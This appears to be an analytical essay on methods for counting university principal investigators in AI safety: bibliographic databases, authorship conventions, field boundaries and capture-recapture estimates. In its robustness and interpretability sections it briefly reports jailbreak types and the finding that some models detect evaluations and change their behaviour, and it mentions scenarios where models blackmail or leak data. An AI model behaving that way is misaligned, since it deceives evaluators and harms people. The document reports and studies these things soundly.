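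For computer scientists, DBLP is a better source. It is a bibliography of their field that adds numbers such as "0001" to tell apart people with the same name. It is less complete for older work. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) compared it with the CVs of 109 professors and found that its coverage of their publications rose from around 55% in the 1980s to over 85% by 2011.

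### Finding out who is a professor now

A paper gives its author's affiliation at the time of publication. ETO keeps that affiliation even if the person has since moved, so a doctoral student who published from Berkeley in 2022 and now runs a group in Toronto still appears under Berkeley. An affiliation also does not show what job the person had. Counting faculty therefore requires matching the authors against a separate list of current faculty.

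For computer science, CSRankings is the obvious faculty list to use. Its entries are easy to match with papers because its *Faculty Submission* form requires an ORCID and the exact DBLP name, including any disambiguation number, for every new entry. The site took its latest publication data from DBLP in July 2026. It can be used to confirm that an author is a professor, but not to identify which faculty work on safety, because it sorts research into areas such as cryptography, robotics, and economics and computation.

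*Computer Science Open Data* (Huang) presents Drafty, a public dataset of computer science professors in the United States and Canada who can be a student's sole adviser. It lists each professor's subfield and degrees, and the year they joined their university. The year helps identify new professors, whose earlier papers will mostly list another institution.

If an author is missing from both databases, as most philosophers and lawyers will be, someone has to check their web page. This is slow but feasible. Way and colleagues worked from a hand-built list of all 5,032 regular faculty in the 205 North American computing departments that award doctorates, with career histories taken mainly from CVs and home pages. Checking a few hundred safety authors would take one person a week or two.

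### Last authors as group leaders

In most laboratory sciences and in machine learning, the student who did most of the work is listed first and the head of the group last, so last authorship is a quick way to guess who is a PI. It also puts an upper limit on the count, because the tracker's 2,328 papers can have at most 2,328 different last authors, whether professors or not.

The custom doesn't hold where authors appear in alphabetical order. Way and colleagues found that 11% of the venues in their data, with 15% of the papers, had far more alphabetical author lists than chance would produce. These venues included all the top conferences in theoretical computer science but none of the top machine-learning conferences. Last authorship should therefore work for the tracker's papers, but not for a theorist who proves results about alignment or for many economists, who usually list authors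 alphabetically too.

Short author lists are often alphabetical by accident. Two authors have a one in two chance of being in alphabetical order, and three have a one in six chance. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) accounted for this by randomly shuffling the author lists of the papers it studied. Depending on the discipline, 15% to 22% of the real lists were alphabetical, compared with 14% to 20% of the shuffled ones. The study concluded that only 1.58% of papers were alphabetical on purpose and treated the last author as project leader throughout. *Gender differences in collaboration and career progression in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) was more cautious and excluded every alphabetical paper when identifying PIs. That would remove about half of all two-author papers. For safety research, it makes more sense to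 exclude only the venues that customarily list authors alphabetically.

A count based on last authorship will also miss many new professors. Way and colleagues found that computer science faculty move gradually from first to last author, and that the balance settles only around the eighth year after hiring. A second-year assistant professor may still be first author on much of her work. Assistant professors make up 28 of the 64 faculty on the Future of Life Institute's list.

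Established professors aren't always the last author either. According to *Authority and Authorship*, research professors in biomedicine are last author on only about half of their papers. When two professors supervise a student together, one has to be listed second to last. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026) cites evidence that middle authors increasingly contribute ideas as well, and warns that ignoring them may misrepresent who leads.

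Counting last authors can also include people who are not faculty. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the tracker's safety papers and led 42 of them. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, led another 48. The last author of a MATS paper may well be a mentor at a company rather than a professor.

Biomedical studies give some idea of what share of authors remain after this step, but their figures differ. *Neurodegenerative Diseases and Cholesterol*, a survey of one research field, found that about 3,100 people had been last author on an article, 10% of everyone who had published in the field. *Dynamics of co-authorship and productivity across different fields of scientific research* randomly sampled 400 American authors from three medical fields and found that 135 (34%) were PIs. Part of the difference comes from the method, since a PI who was only ever a middle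 author in the cholesterol field wouldn't be among the 3,100. With 5,000 safety authors, the two percentages would give 500 or 1,700 PIs, so a ratio from another field can't replace looking people up.

### How many papers are enough

Most people who publish on a subject do so once. In 1926 Alfred Lotka described the pattern with a formula:

authors with X papers = C / Xⁿ

Lotka's law estimates the number of authors with k papers as C/k^n, where C is the number with exactly one paper and n is usually about 2. With n = 2, a quarter as many authors have two papers as have one, and a ninth as many have three. McAleese found that n = 2.3 was a better fit for six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. About 80 people had posted once, so the formula gives about 16 people with two posts and six with three.

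Summing the formula over every possible X shows how a minimum number of papers affects a count. For n = 2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is 1.645, so 1/1.645, or 61%, of authors have a single paper, and a two-paper minimum would remove all of them. Among last authors in the cholesterol field, 81% had only one article, which corresponds to an n of about 2.85. The table starts from 1,000 authors in each case.

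| Exponent n | At least one paper | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the usual value) | 1,000 | 392 | 240 |
| 2.3 (Alignment Forum posts) | 1,000 | 302 | 160 |
| 2.85 (cholesterol last authors) | 1,000 | 190 | 78 |

Requiring two papers instead of one cuts the count by 61% to 81%, more than most of the other choices in this section. The loss among safety professors is probably at the lower end of that range, because Lotka's formula describes all authors, including students who write one paper and leave, whereas professors stay for decades and put their names on their students' work. The result also depends on which papers are counted, since two papers across three highly selective conferences is a much stricter requirement than two anywhere in ETO's collection.

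Studies of other fields require a minimum number of last-author papers to count someone as a PI. She and colleagues count a physicist as a PI from the third last-author paper. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* requires two last-author papers with at least one co-author. Such rules would be too strict if applied to safety papers alone. Suppose a professor has three safety papers and a 50% chance of being last author on each. That professor has only a 50% chance of being last author on at least two, so a rule requiring two last-author safety papers would miss half of such professors.

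It is better to check separately whether a professor leads a group and whether she works on safety. Her whole publication record, together with a faculty database, can show whether she leads a group. Her safety papers can then count regardless of her position in the author list. Two safety papers in the past three years is a reasonable minimum for automatic inclusion. People with one should be checked by hand, because some will be new professors whose only student works on alignment. Two papers are weak evidence for someone who publishes 30 a year, so safety must still make up the minimum share of a person's research.

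### An invented example: from 100 papers to PIs

Suppose a classifier has flagged 100 papers as safety research and someone wants to count the PIs behind them. The first value below is ETO's measured precision, and the rest are invented. The ranges are guesses at how far off each value might be.

| Step | Value | Range | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged papers that really are about safety | 73% | 65–80% | 73 papers |
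| Different last authors per paper, after fixing lumps and splits | 0.75 | 0.70–0.80 | 55 people |
| Last authors who are faculty PIs now | 60% | 50–70% | 33 PIs |
| Extra PIs who were not last author | +15% | +5% to +30% | 38 PIs |
| PIs with at least two of the safety papers | 30% | 20–40% | 11 PIs |

The count is 38 PIs if one paper is enough and 11 if the minimum is two. The 11 would fall to 5 if every value were at the bottom of its range and rise to 23 if every value were at the top. If errors in different steps are unrelated, they will usually cancel in part, which gives a range of about 7 to 16. More than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last row, so checking how many papers each PI has written would narrow the range more than improving the classifier.

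The table starts with flagged papers, so it omits PIs whose papers the classifier missed. At ETO's recall, the classifier would have missed about 18 papers besides the 73 real ones it flagged. Some of their authors will already be among the 38 because of another paper, and the rest have to be found in directories and grant lists.

Multiplying the result by 560 to match ETO's 56,000 articles would also be a mistake. In a larger set, the same professors appear repeatedly, so each paper adds fewer new people, but more professors have at least two papers. The first effect lowers the count per paper and the second raises it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Getting the total for a large set requires running every step on the whole set. Checking a random sample of a few dozen cases at each step can then replace the invented ranges with measured ones.

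## Whether robustness, interpretability and fairness faculty should count

A search of publications brings up many professors who work on robustness, interpretability or fairness and seldom mention alignment. The total depends heavily on whether they are included. Interpretability papers make up more than a quarter of the safety papers in the conference tracker, where fairness is a separate category. In a dataset of conference authors from 2025, counting people who publish on both safety and ethics as safety researchers nearly triples their number.

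Judging each professor's recent papers works better than including or excluding whole fields. A decision for a whole field would be quicker, but it would misclassify many people, since two professors of robustness may do work that has little in common. The useful question to ask about the papers differs by field.

### The case for breadth, and an earlier map

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues against treating AI safety as mainly a project of preventing existential catastrophe. It argues that this framing may exclude researchers who came to safety by another route, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the catastrophic predictions against safety measures in general.

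They reviewed the field's literature, most of it peer-reviewed, to show how wide the field already is. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. This gave 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and dropped any paper that was not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as its motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383 papers, 14% of those found.

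The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the theoretical papers on superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering in aviation and medicine.

The review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. Its proportions are less informative, because the search terms included "robust" but had no equivalent for fairness or interpretability. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh applied their own purpose rule by dropping papers with no safety motive, so even the case for a broad definition doesn't justify counting every professor who has "robust" in her paper titles.

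An earlier map, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), used a database at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that groups papers into clusters by their citations to each other. Toner and Acharya found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a safety keyword. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of papers from each and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant to safety. The last column of the table is the size of each cluster multiplied by the share of its papers that seemed relevant.

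| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,900 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,700 |

(The appendix gives lower relevant shares than the main text for two reward-learning clusters, 56% instead of 81% for one and 59% instead of 62% for the other. Using the lower shares would reduce that row to about 2,500.)

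Reward learning means having a system work out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. Toner and Acharya thought it the most awkward fit of the three areas because much of the work aimed at things like making robots more responsive to individual users, even though reward learning sounds closer to alignment than the other two. Robustness formed the clearest category. They had no category or keywords for fairness because they took "AI safety" to mean technical research on unintended behaviour. They also set aside a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI because it was not mainly technical. Such a map can leave out a philosopher who writes only about superintelligence while including a computer scientist who studies how to make image classifiers mislabel pictures.

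### Robustness

Robustness has been on technical safety agendas from early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues that influenced later safety research, listed five problems. One was robustness to distributional shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it.

Jailbreaks give robustness faculty a more current claim to being counted. Someone who writes a jailbreak is looking for an input that makes a trained model fail, and robustness researchers have studied that problem for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses jailbreaks as its example of a robustness failure and mentions a 2025 study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks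 on 19 models in public use. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that a sufficiently powerful jailbroken model could do enormous damage in the wrong hands or outside human control.

Robustness research may also matter for alignment when there is no human attacker. Future AI agents may choose their actions using a neural network that estimates how good each action is for people. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring actions will tend to find ones the network wrongly rates as good, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier mislabels. If so, research on reducing such errors is alignment research, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way.

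Much of the field, however, has worked on a narrower problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) described most research on adversarial examples, such as slightly altered images that fool a program, as a "toy game" in image recognition. The game is clear and difficult, which makes it good for basic research, but it doesn't model real-world security.

Skill at this game may not carry over to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the image version, an attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label, and there is an agreed limit on how much the attacker may change the image (for example, 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel). The attacker can also calculate which small changes would most increase the model's error. For language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer and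 no agreed limit on the attacker. Text comes in separate units, so this calculation helps less, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. The paper adds that even the simpler image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and warns that another decade may bring no meaningful progress.

That is a severe judgement from inside the field, but it hardly supports leaving out the field's professors. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier published on how to evaluate defences properly, and they now apply the same scepticism to defences for language models. Robustness researchers know how defences that seem sound fail, and a doctoral student working on jailbreaks would want a supervisor who knows that. The argument applies more strongly to professors who still work only on the toy game.

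#### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem in *Safetywashing*. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever companies build more capable models, someone can present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and mention grant applications as one place where researchers have a reason to do it.

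To measure it, they first collected the results of dozens of language models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced these to one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model is always the safer one, zero means that capability and safety results are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

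About half the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. The robustness results were split:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions selected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
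| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with a computed string of text at the end | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD | Images with small computed changes to the pixels | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

(For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.)

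This finding and the complaint about toy problems apply to different professors. The toy problem is the one in the PGD row, and ordinary progress in image recognition doesn't solve it. ImageNet-A looks more practical because it uses real photographs, but it measures almost the same thing as accuracy. The finding also applies to some work that is called alignment. MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. Excluding every professor whose benchmark tracks capability would therefore remove part of the alignment faculty while still counting those who work on altered pixels.

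The finding is also about benchmarks, and a professor can do sound research with a poor one. If she compares two versions of the same model, one with her defence and one without, general capability explains little of the difference in their scores. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

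Later studies support the general warning but make any single correlation look less dependable. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones.

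Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test when they measured accuracy on both kinds of record, but 0.16 when they measured only how often the model recognised harmless records as harmless. The benchmark and the models were the same, so whether "safety" tracked capability depended on the metric. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

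A list of approved benchmarks is therefore a poor way to decide which professors to count. It would need revising with each new study, and the same professor could qualify or not depending on which metric she reported.

#### A test for robustness papers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three common reasons for studying defences: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human-level ability. Someone deciding whether to count a professor can look for these reasons in the introductions of her papers from the past three years, and ask who or what supplies the difficult input and what happens if the defence fails.

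A paper passes the narrow test if the system is general-purpose and the failure could lead to misuse or loss of control. Casper and colleagues similarly limit their agenda to general-purpose AI and exclude self-driving cars. The broad definition includes work on keeping any AI system reliable.

A hypothetical professor has eight recent papers. Three are on pixel attacks, two on road-sign recognition for cars, two on jailbreaks, and one on improving the accuracy of an image classifier. Seven pass the broad test, but only the two jailbreak papers pass the narrow one, just enough to meet a threshold of a quarter. She is a borderline case in a narrow count, so whoever is counting should check what her current students are doing. If the same student was first author on both jailbreak papers and has since left, she may have no narrow safety work under way.

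### Interpretability

The argument for counting interpretability faculty has grown stronger as behavioural tests have become harder to trust. Casper and colleagues report that some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If a model may behave well only when it detects a test, evaluators need evidence from inside the model. Some interpretability methods already give some indication of what a model internally treats as true, which could help distinguish a lie from a mistake.

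This kind of research also suits universities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research for importance and for how much $10 million could achieve in two years. The specialists rated work on a deep understanding of models as highly important but unlikely to yield much with that money in that time. A professor with a permanent post and doctoral students who stay for five years can take on such problems. The survey is only a rough guide, because 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only three or four of them rated some areas.

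But much of what computer scientists call interpretability or explainability has another purpose. One of the two clusters that Toner and Acharya found, with 1,483 papers, was about extracting decision rules from neural networks, for instance by turning a trained network into a list of if–then statements. Such tools can help a doctor or a bank see why a narrow system gave a particular answer. Toner and Acharya suggest that European data-protection law, which refers to a right to an explanation, may have sped up this research in the European Union. Complying with the law is a good reason to do the work, but we can't infer much from it about whether a professor studies, or wants to study, deception in language models.

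They found it much harder to judge relevance here than in robustness. They rejected a cluster of 548 papers, mostly on language processing, of which they thought about 16% were relevant. Some of those papers examined how models represent language, and others tried to build better models. They also rejected 339 papers on "disentanglement", which means training a model so that its internal variables correspond to recognisable features of the world. Such models are easier to interpret, but researchers often want them for other reasons.

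The continuity between older and current interpretability work is a good reason to expect that a professor of explainable AI could supervise a thesis on language models, but not a reason to include her in a count of current narrow work before she does so. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that interpretability methods have existed since the rise of deep learning, often under the name of explainable AI. The most-cited paper in the clusters dates from 2014 and shows how to visualise what happens inside an image-recognition network. A correlation can't settle whether to count such work either, because Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study for lack of well-established benchmarks.

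For a professor's recent papers, the useful questions are which model she explains, who will use the explanation, and what they could do with it. Consider four invented papers:

- A heat map shows a radiologist which part of an X-ray led a program to suspect a tumour. This counts only under the broad definition.
- An analysis identifies the internal steps by which a chatbot decides to refuse a dangerous request, and finds how an attacker could switch them off. This counts under both.
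- A study locates where a language model keeps track of singular and plural nouns. It counts as explainability under a broad content rule. For a narrow count, it needs some sign that the author wants the method for checking a model's aims or honesty.
- A detector reads a model's internals to tell when the model has realised that it is in a test. This counts under both.

A hurried counter will misclassify papers like the study of nouns. They use the same models and often the same tools as the refusal paper, so a classifier that reads only abstracts could easily group them with it. Many interpretability professors write both kinds of paper, so the group's web page or a recent grant summary may be more informative than another title.

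### Fairness

Fairness research deals with harm that AI systems already do to people. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that gender-classification programs already on sale were unreliable for darker-skinned women. If AI safety means preventing harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, it includes much of this work.

Ren and colleagues found that their three main bias benchmarks had correlations with capability of −37.3%, 28.5% and 33.2%, all low by their standard. On this measure, fairness has a better claim to be separate from capability than the usual tests of alignment with human preferences. The results also don't support the argument, made by some people, that the problem will resolve itself because more capable models understand racism better and will follow an instruction to avoid it.

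That claim also depends on the metric. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, includes questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may have misread the question. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, although it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. In another benchmark, models guess whether a person earns over $50,000. A model with more accurate information about real inequality may give answers that differ more between groups, and so look less fair. The low correlations of 2024 therefore give reason to doubt that bias will disappear on its own, but they don't prove that every fairness paper addresses a separate problem.

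The case against counting fairness faculty as safety faculty rests mostly on their different goals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. Safety researchers attack models to find dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting and ask whose interests they serve. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They complain that worry about speculative catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI harms now, and safety researchers complain that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

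Studies of technical safety often leave this work out. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately omitted research on social factors from their list of 105 areas, as Toner and Acharya had done with social research three years earlier. Casper and colleagues include methods for balancing the views of different groups, but warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical fixes distract from deeper problems of bias and power. Counting fairness scholars carries a similar risk. If a total for AI safety includes several hundred of them, a reader may think the safety field is working hard on inequality, although some of those scholars would say it neglects the subject.

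Some of these faculty would reject the "AI safety" label. Gebru has published an essay in *Wired* called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has funded and staffed much of the work on existential risk. The title attacks one brand of safety and may leave room for others. Still, it is awkward that Gebru has written against the term's best-known users, because she co-authored the standard example of safety research under the broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that some researchers question whether the "AI safety" community contributes anything distinctive, citing an essay by the linguist Emily Bender.

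A researcher's dislike of a label doesn't change what her papers are about, so a statistical count can include her without asking. If her name is published, however, applicants will assume that she wants students interested in AI safety. Listing someone who has publicly criticised the field would therefore be misleading and discourteous. The simplest solution is to record these researchers' subject as "fairness" and report their number separately within the broad total. Anyone who wants to publish the names as possible supervisors should ask the professors first.

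A paper should count if it measures or reduces a harm that an AI system causes. An audit of a hiring program that ranks women lower would count, but a study that uses machine learning to find hospitals that undertreat poor patients would not, however valuable it is, because the hospitals cause the harm. Roytburg and Miller made the same distinction when they told their language model to reject papers that apply AI to an ethical problem in another field.

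Few fairness papers will pass the narrow test. A paper might pass if it presents a method for finding hidden preferences in a general-purpose model, since the same method could reveal a bias against a group of people or an aim of the model's own. A professor with one such paper among ten belongs only in the broad count.

### How far safety and ethics authors overlap

Roytburg and Miller provide the best numbers on people who work on both safety and ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, safety, and ethics between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML weren't yet available. They kept the roughly 11,800 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that weren't mainly about either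 subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by dividing the number of safety keywords each one matched by its total number of keyword matches. They classed a paper as purely safety if it scored 1, purely ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

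| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 are safety researchers if mixed authors don't count and 3,561 if they do. (It is a coincidence that there are 2,328 mixed authors and also 2,328 papers in the conference tracker.) The choice matters less for the full list of authors, because most people on it have only one paper and few single papers are mixed. Counting mixed authors there raises the total from 9,634 to 13,426.

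Authors with several papers have more chances to match both lists. If every author had two papers drawn at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed. The actual figure is 51%, even though some authors have many more than two papers. So authors tend to stay on one side, but about half of the regular authors have published something that matches the other side's vocabulary.

This seems hard to reconcile with the headline finding that 83.1% of collaborations take place within a community. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Those authors can't be the pure groups in the table, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together without at least one of them becoming mixed.

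The calculation probably assigned every author to either safety or ethics, depending on which keywords they matched more often. The published percentages fit this reading. Of the collaborations involving safety authors, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations within safety, there would then be about 36 between safety and ethics and 77 within ethics, so 177 of 213, or 83.1%, would stay within a community. The finding shows that people mostly write with others who lean the same way, but not that few people work on both subjects.

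Some of the other evidence for a divide is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Of safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors.

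The keywords make the mixed group look more interdisciplinary than it probably is. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in the abstract of almost any fairness paper. The ethics list includes "misinformation", which a paper on jailbreaks might well mention as an example of harmful output. Explainability and interpretability are on the safety list, while transparency on its own is on the ethics list, so the classification of a professor of explainable AI may depend on which of these words she uses. AI governance counts as ethics, which would put a law professor who writes only about catastrophic risk among the 1,003.

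In a trial on papers sorted by hand, the keywords wrongly matched 41% of unrelated papers to safety and 56% to ethics. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, and it agreed with one human checker on 109 of 120 decisions and with the other on 113. But it decided only which papers stayed in, and the labels in the table still come from the keywords.

The lower figure isn't a narrow count either, because a paper on noisy images or on explaining a medical program can count as purely safety in this dataset if it uses none of the ethics terms. Leaving out the mixed group removes some people who work on catastrophic risk, and the remaining count still includes some who have never written about it.

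Most importantly, the table counts authors, not principal investigators. If a professor and four students write two papers together, they add five people to the table, but only one of them leads a group. Anyone using the data would first need to match the authors against a list of current faculty, then apply the tests above to the papers of a random sample from each group. If 40 out of 100 sampled mixed faculty passed the narrow test, about 40% of all mixed faculty would belong in the narrow count, give or take ten percentage points. Checking the purely safety faculty in the same way would show how many of them to remove.

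## Combining the lists into one estimate

Many people appear on more than one list, so the lists have to be merged to count how many different people have been found so far. The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many people are on neither, but this estimate depends on assumptions that tend not to hold for lists of professors.

### One row per person

A merged list should have one row for each person, with columns for:

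- every form of the person's name, including the original script if it isn't the Latin alphabet
- the current post, taken from the university's own website
- the evidence for inclusion, with papers or projects that someone has read kept apart from mere appearances on other lists
- the definition the person meets (narrow, broad only or undecided)
- the date when someone last checked the row

The evidence column matters because people can copy a name from one list to another without reading the person's papers. Appearing on three lists may therefore be weaker evidence that a professor works on AI alignment and safety than appearing on one list and having someone look at her last ten papers.

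As an example, take the April 2024 copy of the Future of Life Institute page, with 34 faculty, and the supervisor list from 80,000 Hours, with 58 people. Professors apply to join the first, which will be called the membership list here, while a compiler chose the names on the second. A few entries show what the merger has to deal with:

| Person | Difficulty | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Has a middle name on one list only | One row, both forms |
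| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Loses an accent on one list | One row, both forms |
| David Krueger | At Cambridge on both lists, but at Montreal on a research centre's page | Check with the universities |
| Samuel Bowman | On both lists, but the university group closed in 2024 | Keep the row, don't count it |
| Peter Clark | Works at a nonprofit laboratory | Keep the row, don't count it |

Rows for people who don't count are worth keeping, because otherwise the next person to find Clark's name will add it again.

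Comparing the two lists name by name gives 17 people on both, so the lists contain 34 + 58 − 17 = 75 different people. A program that looked only for identical names would count Steinhardt and Fisac twice and report 77.

The newest copy of the Future of Life Institute page, with 64 faculty, is harder for such a program to match. Oxford's Philip Torr has joined, but the supervisor list spells his name "Phillip". Another Oxford professor, Osborne, now has a different first name on the membership list. The two lists share 19 people, but matching identical spellings finds only 15 of them. Another stored copy of the page has 63 faculty because it lacks Fazl Barez. Without a date, "the Future of Life Institute list" could therefore refer to at least three different lists.

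### Estimating how many people are on neither list

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate, for example, how many fish live in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 and find that 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch has marks, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which would be about 400.

For professors, the membership list is the first catch and the supervisor list is the second. Half of the 34 members are also on the supervisor list. If that list includes half of everyone else in the field too, its 58 people are half of the total, and the total is 116. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the lists and m for the number of people on both:

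total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 34 × 58 / 17 = 116

This simple formula tends to come out too high when the overlap is small. If chance had put 12 people on both lists instead of 17, the estimate would be 164, or 48 more. With 22 on both it would be 90, which is only 26 less. The errors upward are bigger than the errors downward, so they don't average out. (With no overlap at all, the formula would divide by zero.) A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman largely removes the problem by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

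total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (35 × 59 / 18) − 1 ≈ 114

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The standard error here is the square root of 35 × 59 × 17 × 41 / (18² × 19), or about 15.3. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 144. The lists contain 75 people, so by this estimate they omit about 39, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 69.

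### How far to trust the 114

The calculation assumes that both lists draw from the same fixed population, that everyone in it has the same chance of being on a given list, and that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. It also assumes that every name belongs there and that nobody has missed a match. None of this is quite true of these lists, and small changes to the data move the result:

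| Version | Members | Supervisors | On both | Different people | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 members, matched by hand | 34 | 58 | 17 | 75 | 114 |
| The same, identical spellings only | 34 | 58 | 15 | 77 | 128 |
| Without Clark and Michael Hippke, a lecturer at an observatory | 33 | 57 | 17 | 73 | 109 |
| Without Bowman as well | 32 | 56 | 16 | 72 | 110 |
| Newest members, matched by hand | 64 | 58 | 19 | 103 | 191 |
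| The same, identical spellings only | 64 | 58 | 15 | 107 | 239 |

The fifth row is the most worrying because using a newer copy of one list raises the estimate from 114 to 191. The new interval, about 135 to 246, barely overlaps the old one. Half of the 34 earlier members are on the supervisor list, but only two of the 30 later ones are, Torr and Zhijing Jin. So the supervisor list was more likely to include the kind of professor who joined the institute's community early.

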